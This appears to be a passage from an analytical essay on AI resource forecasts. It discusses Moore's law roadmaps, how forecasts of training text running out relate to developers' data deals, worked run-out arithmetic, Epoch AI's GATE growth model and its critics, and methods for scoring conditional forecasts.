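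According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore used his forecast, which became known as Moore's law, as a tool for managing Fairchild and Intel. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment in time, so he and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also established roadmaps that set the direction and pace of innovation. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the American roadmap to 1992. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the international version continued until 2016.

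Chip companies depend on one another, so a schedule they share can come true because they all follow it. A company that develops a new etching machine has no customers for it if it is two years early and loses them to a competitor if it is two years late. Each supplier therefore aims for the date it expects the others to meet. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven quotes Moore as saying that his law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

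But part of the law's accuracy comes from revision. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time from one year to about two, which cut the predicted growth over ten years from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. He expected the slowdown to arrive by 1980, after a new kind of memory chip had used up the gains from clever design. That chip failed because background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. Mollick adds that people changed which chips they counted, replacing microprocessors with memory chips on the charts because memory chips had more transistors. He concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each adapted to the industry of its time.

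It is harder to say what chip companies would have done without the law. Moore originally argued that putting more components on a chip lowered the cost of each one until defects ruined too many chips, and that the number of components at which this happened rose every year as manufacturing improved. Companies could therefore save money by adding components each year, even without knowing about the law. Components per chip also doubled every year in the decade before 1975, faster than at any time under the roadmaps, which suggests that rapid progress did not need a shared schedule.

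Competition and falling costs would probably have produced much of the progress anyway, and the roadmaps probably made its timing more regular. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* takes a similar view. It calls the law self-fulfilling, but credits the companies that saw its benefits and feared falling behind their competitors. The evidence that these companies used the forecast is much stronger than any similar evidence in AI, because the roadmaps set targets and the people who wrote them explained why.

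### Whether the text forecasts changed anything

Villalobos and colleagues published their forecast in 2022 and revised it in June 2024. Newspapers around the world covered the revised version. O'Brien's Associated Press article, *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster* (2024), described both the forecast and AI companies' efforts to secure more data. A reader could easily conclude that the companies were responding to the forecast.

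The dates rule this out for the 2024 version. According to O'Brien, technology companies were already signing deals for text from Reddit and news publishers when the study appeared. A month earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the company had experimented with generating large amounts of synthetic data.

The 2022 version came early enough to have influenced those decisions, but the only evidence that it did is the timing, which can't separate its effect from that of ChatGPT, released shortly afterward. ChatGPT is the more obvious cause of most of what followed. Publishers could see that companies were making money from models trained on their articles, and developers had to compete for millions of new users.

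The forecast had a clearer effect on researchers. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose 2023 study measured the value of repeated text, cited the 2022 forecast in their introduction to motivate their question of what to do when data run out. Penedo and colleagues, who published a study of filtered web text the same year, also raised the worry that high-quality data might soon run out. The findings of these two studies are the main reasons the forecast later moved to 2028.

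The 2022 forecast may therefore have made itself somewhat less accurate. It encouraged research into making text last longer, which showed that developers had more usable text than the forecast assumed. However, Hoffmann and colleagues had published their advice on data a few months earlier. Anyone planning to follow it could see that text might become scarce, so somebody would probably have studied repetition soon anyway. The forecast may have brought that work forward by some months, but nobody can measure this from the papers.

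The laboratories had even less need of an outside forecast. They know how many tokens they have collected, how many their filters discard and how large their next training run will be, while outsiders have to estimate all three. A laboratory that sees that it is running low on data will look for substitutes, and one that needs permission to use an archive will pay for it. On this sceptical view, what the laboratories knew and the prices they faced explain everything they did, and the published date only described a problem they already knew about.

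The 2024 revision allows a rough test of whether the forecast was driving developers to buy text. Villalobos and colleagues moved the date four years later, although the amount of text in the world had hardly changed. If the forecast had been driving purchases, developers should then have become less eager to buy. Instead they kept signing large deals, including Amazon's with *The New York Times* in 2025. This favours the sceptics, but it isn't decisive, because some buyers also wanted to show the text in their products, and lawsuits gave them another reason to pay.

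If people responded only weakly to the forecast, ignoring that response caused only a small error. Suppose that in the worked example each year of warning postponed the run-out by a tenth of a year instead of half. Announcing 2028 would then move the run-out to 2028.8, and an announcement of 2028.7 would come true. This correction of 0.7 years is small compared with the forecast's six-year interval.

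### Compute forecasts and the people who use them

There is better evidence about who reads forecasts of compute. Epoch AI (2026), in a report on its own impact, lists paid consultations with the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates, the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind commissioned a study of whether AI could keep scaling until 2030. Epoch AI's staff also briefed members of the US Congress, and the International Energy Agency and the Federal Reserve mentioned its work in their publications.

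One of those readers, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds AI research and policy, said that Epoch AI's reports often supplied figures for an analysis of AI timelines that informs the foundation's grants. Another, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, said he relied heavily on Epoch AI's database of computing clusters for a report on German compute strategy, which informed conversations with senior policymakers.

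These statements show that people with money and influence use Epoch AI's figures, but not that a run-out forecast changed anyone's decision. Fox used data about existing computers. Muehlhauser used estimates as inputs to another forecast, and the grants that forecast informs would have little direct effect on the supply of chips or electricity. Epoch AI also chose which statements to print, in a report that asked for $3 million in donations.

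Investors and developers had other reasons to spend. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it knew much about future supply before it commissioned the study. The lenders who financed Anthropic's chips had collateral and a guarantee, and builders could follow chip rents as they rose and fell during 2026. A published forecast might have made some of them more confident, but they would be expected to act the same way without it.

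A forecast could become more or less accurate if people acted on it. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training compute could probably keep growing on trend until 2030, with electricity as the first limit. An investor reassured by that conclusion might pay for a larger data centre, which would make the forecast more accurate. If power companies read the same study and built more plants, electricity might no longer be the first limit, which would make that part of the forecast wrong.

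Electricity is also where a published forecast is most likely to influence investment. A transmission line takes about ten years to complete, so today's power price is a poor guide to whether the line will be needed. Planners have to rely on a forecast, and they know less about future training runs than the laboratories do. EPRI, an energy research organisation whose members include many electricity companies, commissioned a report from Epoch AI on how much power AI training will need. If one of those companies built a line because of the report, its planning documents and applications to regulators would probably cite it. Those citations would be better evidence of influence than the fact that the forecast came before the investment.

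## Building responses into a forecast and scoring it afterwards

The simplest way to include people's responses in a run-out forecast is to change the numbers in the crossing formula. Suppose the stock of text is 30 times what the largest training run uses today and demand grows 2.4-fold a year, which are roughly the figures behind the 2028 forecast. Demand then reaches the stock in 3.9 years.

Developers could respond by finding substitutes that triple the effective stock. They could also reduce the text needed to train an equally good model by a factor of 1.3 each year, so that demand grows only 1.85-fold a year. The table shows how many years pass before demand reaches the stock.

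| | Demand grows 2.4-fold | Demand grows 1.85-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Stock as estimated | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Stock tripled | 5.1 | 7.3 |

The substitutes alone add 1.25 years to the original 3.9, and the savings alone add 1.66. With both, the formula gives 7.3 years, more than the 6.8 from adding the two gains. The substitutes triple the stock, which then lasts until demand has tripled once more. That takes 1.25 years at the old growth rate but 1.8 years at the lower rate the savings produce. The effects therefore multiply: the substitutes make the time 1.32 times as long, the savings 1.43 times, and both together 1.89 times.

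The timing of substitutes hardly affects the date when text runs out. Training doesn't use up text, so substitutes that arrive in the third year postpone that date as much as substitutes that arrive tomorrow. Savings, however, help less if they start late. If developers start saving text only after two years, demand will already have grown nearly sixfold, and the savings alone will make the stock last 4.7 years instead of 5.5.

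Nobody knows how large either response will be. Suppose each has a 25% chance of not happening, a 50% chance of being the size given above, and a 25% chance of being much larger.

| | No savings | 1.3 times less text each year | 1.69 times less text each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitutes | 3.9 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Stock tripled | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| Stock nine times larger | 6.4 | 9.1 | 16.0 |

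If the two responses are independent, the median is still 7.3 years, but the average is 8.2 because the late dates are further from the median than the early ones. There is a 31% chance that text lasts less than six years and a 38% chance that it lasts more than nine. Villalobos and colleagues use a finer version of this method. They describe each input by a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and calculate the result for many random draws.

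Treating the responses as independent is also an assumption. A shortage might push laboratories to work on substitutes and savings together, so that both succeed or both fail. The possible results are then 3.9, 7.3 and 16 years. Alternatively, success with substitutes might remove the reason to save text, which would narrow the range to between 6.4 and 9.7 years. A forecaster who gives a range for each response therefore also has to say how the responses are linked.

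### A model in which investment and compute determine each other

So far the sizes of the responses have been guesses. In practice companies decide how much to spend on AI by estimating what it will earn, which depends on how capable it becomes, which depends on what they spend. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, built a model of this loop for the whole world economy at Epoch AI. It runs as follows:

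1. Part of the world's output pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software.
2. Chips and software together provide effective compute, which the model divides between training AI and running it.
3. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do at work, and the compute for running it determines how many "digital workers" do each task.
4. The digital workers raise output, which pays for more chips and research.

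Several assumptions slow the loop down. Chips lose about 30% of their value a year, and expanding the supply quickly costs more per chip. If the stock of chips grows by a fraction *x* in a year, before subtracting worn-out chips, the model multiplies their normal cost by

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

where *a* and *χ* set how steeply costs rise. The researchers consider values of *χ* above 2. With *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3, doubling the stock in a year makes each new chip cost 2.3 times as much as usual, and quadrupling it makes each cost seven times as much. Hardware and software also have ceilings. If software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient and has already become 100 times as efficient, half the distance on a logarithmic scale is left, and the model halves the rate of progress.

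The other brake is work that AI can't do yet. The model combines tasks into total labour *V* by

$$V = \left(\int_0^1 x_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

with *x*ᵢ the amount of task *i* that people and AI perform. The default value of *ρ* is −0.65, which means that more of one task is worth little without more of the others. If AI did an unlimited amount of 30% of the tasks and every displaced worker moved to the remaining 70%, total labour would rise only 2.5-fold. If the displaced workers could not move, it would rise 1.7-fold.

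In the model, all decisions are made by a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who knows the future and spends whatever maximises people's welfare over time. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, and that output would grow by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), most tasks become automatable within two decades even under conservative assumptions.

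Potlogea and Ho consider the 23% figure extremely unlikely, so they tried three additions to make the model more conservative. In one, the planner ignores some of the benefits of research, as a company does when competitors can copy its ideas. In another, the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers can't switch tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. The first two together cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

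Even 15% is far more than anyone spends. The $25 trillion is more than thirty times the capital spending that Epoch AI projects for the hyperscalers in 2026. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they can't identify its cause. A simpler explanation is that lenders and companies don't know the future, as the planner does, and can't collect most of the benefits the planner would count.

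### What the model's critics found

Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. When they changed the website's setting for the range of compute over which automation happens, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028, although Fradkin says nobody has a clue what that range is. The most pessimistic settings allowed still gave 10% growth in 2030, so a user who thinks AI might not transform the economy at all can't enter that view.

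They object to the planner too. Competing laboratories repeat one another's training runs, so Benzell would divide the compute for training by five. He concedes that this would delay the forecast dates by only a year or so if compute grows tenfold every year or two. *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises the model for ignoring regulatory, legal and social frictions, an omission that would also make its dates too early.

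Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, thinks the model forecasts progress that is too slow. In his review for Epoch AI, he calls some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people at research. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the one he considers most likely. Potlogea and Ho mention criticism from both sides as a reason to take the results seriously, but this is weak support because a model can err in one direction on investment and in the other on research.

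Golub, an economist who also reviewed the model, was more favourable but doubted that *ρ* would stay fixed. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff may later replace or supervise them, so tasks that now complement each other could become substitutes. He also asked how the conclusions would change if the growth curves were "logistic curves masquerading as exponential". The model partly addresses this by including ceilings, although nobody knows where those ceilings are.

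For forecasting run-out dates, the model's largest gap is that it leaves out data, so it can't predict when text will run out or whether a shortage would slow progress. It also leaves out prices. *GATE* lists both as work for later versions, and notes that prices would allow earlier tests because they reflect what people expect. Forecasters can already borrow the model's structure, in which demand depends on earnings and supply costs more the faster it grows. They should also follow the advice in Epoch AI's documentation to change each setting slightly and rerun the model, because a surprising result may come from the program failing to find the best plan.

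### When several inputs could run out

Growth on the old trend ends when the first input runs short. If text and electricity each have an uncertain run-out date, the forecaster needs a probability distribution for the earlier of the two. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes the two dates are independent.

| Within | Text has run out | Electricity has run out | At least one has |
|---|---|---|---|
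| 2 years | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| 3 years | 35% | 23% | 50% |
| 4 years | 50% | 36% | 68% |
| 5 years | 62% | 50% | 81% |

The last column comes from multiplying the chances that each input is still sufficient. After three years these chances are 65% and 77%, so there is a 50% chance that both inputs are still sufficient. The median is four years for a text shortage and five for an electricity shortage, but three for whichever comes first.

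The median date of the first shortage can't be later than the earlier of the two medians. There is a 50% chance that text will have run out by the fourth year, and adding another possible shortage can't lower the chance that something has run out by then. The median would stay at four years if electricity ran out only in cases where text already had. Forecasters who report the earliest single median as the end of the trend therefore usually give too late a date, and each independent constraint they leave out makes the error larger.

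The second shortage is harder to date because the first one affects when it arrives. In the example at the start of this section, text runs out in 3.9 years. If an electricity shortage after three years cut the growth in demand for text from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold, text would last 4.9 years. The probabilities for text in the table must therefore assume enough electricity, and a forecaster who wants both dates has to simulate the two shortages together.

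### Scoring a forecast after the trend has bent

Villalobos and colleagues expect public text to be fully used between 2026 and 2032 "if current LLM development trends continue". If datasets stop growing in 2027 and plenty of text is left in 2032, that outcome neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, which was conditional on continued growth. The forecast is void, like a bet on a cancelled football match.

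Shortages often cause a forecast's condition to fail, which cancels the forecast. As text becomes scarce, developers turn to substitutes, and their demand for human text stops following the trend. Scoring only the forecasts whose conditions held would leave out many of the cases in which people responded.

One remedy is to score the inputs. The stock, the present demand and its growth rate each have a true value, whatever happens later. Scoring them also catches errors that cancel out. If the stock is only 15 times present demand and demand grows 2.0-fold a year, the crossing still comes after 3.9 years, so the date would be right although both inputs were wrong. Several inputs also provide more evidence than one date. If a forecast gives well-judged 95% intervals for ten independent inputs, three or more true values will fall outside their intervals only about 1% of the time.

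Forecasters can also state the response they expect. Someone who predicts that substitutes will triple the stock and savings will cut demand growth to 1.85-fold has forecast a crossing in 7.3 years, without the condition that current trends continue. This is riskier, since the forecaster now has to be right about people's behaviour as well as the stock. It also raises the problem of fixed points if developers react to the published date.

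If the response depends on a decision that nobody can predict, forecasters can publish one date for each option. Whitfill and colleagues did this for two paths of compute spending and released a web tool that converts any other path into a forecast. Once the actual spending is known, researchers can enter it and check whether the rest of the model was right, though only for the path that spending took.

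Prices and substitution rates give the earliest evidence, often years before the run-out date, but they are harder to interpret. A price can rise because supply is short or because customers have found new uses, and it can fall again within months.

### Scoring one text forecast and one compute forecast

The first input to check in the 2028 text forecast is the growth rate. The largest disclosed datasets of spring 2025 were above the top of the forecast's interval, but they included images or model-written text, so the amount of human text could still have been within it. The forecast has no rule for counting such mixtures. The allowance for repetition has held up better, since later experiments on small models support the factor of 3.

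Villalobos and colleagues named the likely responses in advance: synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data, and more efficient use of data. They didn't say how large each would be, so the growth of synthetic data agrees with the paper but can't raise its score much. A forecaster could still make a testable claim about synthetic data, for example that models will have written at least half of the largest disclosed dataset by spring 2028. Models had already written 30% of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. This share is a better intermediate sign than the price of licensed text, because that price often also covers the right to display the text.

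A forecast of when AI will run out of data needs one date for a web that stays open and another for a web whose owners enforce their restrictions on crawling. Forecasters would then use a court ruling or a new law to decide which date to score.

The compute forecast has a different problem. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030. If somebody completes such a run by then, the forecast was right, but if nobody does, it may still have been possible, because developers may have preferred to spend the money on something else. To refute the forecast, we would need to find a developer who had the money and tried to get the chips and electricity but couldn't.

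Its inputs are easier to score. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Part of that growth came from better chips rather than more of them, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but nothing so far suggests the forecast was too optimistic about chip production.

Epoch AI separates the parts of its forecast more clearly. It projects that the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If the system has that many chips at that cost but needs only 6 gigawatts, the forecasters underestimated how efficient chips would become. If all three figures are far too high, budgets probably stopped growing.

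Forecasters can also score the order in which shortages occur. Epoch AI expected electricity to become the limit first and chips second. H100 rents were rising in July although, as Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the world's available compute was tripling every year. The rising rents show a shortage, but rent covers the chip, its building and its electricity, so it doesn't show which of them is short. If electricity were the limit, companies would have chips that they couldn't plug in, and unused chips would get cheaper while rents rose. The price of at least one new Nvidia chip rose too, which suggests that chips were the limit. By late November some rents were falling, so a forecaster who had scored the order in July might have had to revise the score within five months.

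Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists what could break the trends: changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research. Naming these reasons beforehand makes it harder to invent an excuse for a failed forecast later. But the list covers nearly everything that could slow AI down or speed it up, so without a probability for each reason, almost any outcome would fit it.

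### Whether a conditional forecast can be wrong

A sceptic could fairly complain that a forecast can never be proved wrong if it consists only of a date and the words "if current trends continue". The forecasters can take credit if the date turns out to be right, and otherwise say that the trend changed.

Demand for text grew about as the 2022 forecast predicted, but by 2024 the forecasters had raised their estimate of the stock of text 30-fold. They could find this error before the run-out date because they had published their stock and demand estimates separately.

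Forecasters can also be wrong about the condition if they say how likely it is. Suppose they give a 30% chance that the trend will continue until 2028, a 90% chance that text will be fully used by then if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

If text remains, their squared error is 0.34², or about 0.12. A forecaster who ignored the condition and announced 90% would have an error of 0.81. Both forecasters agree on what happens if the trend continues, but only the first scores well, because they also estimated how likely the trend was to continue.

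For this to work, the forecasters would have to define the condition. "The trend continues" could mean that the largest public dataset, counting only text written by people, keeps growing at least 1.9-fold a year, the low end of the interval in Villalobos and colleagues. The forecasters would also have to say how they will score the forecast if laboratories keep their datasets secret, as several of the largest now do.
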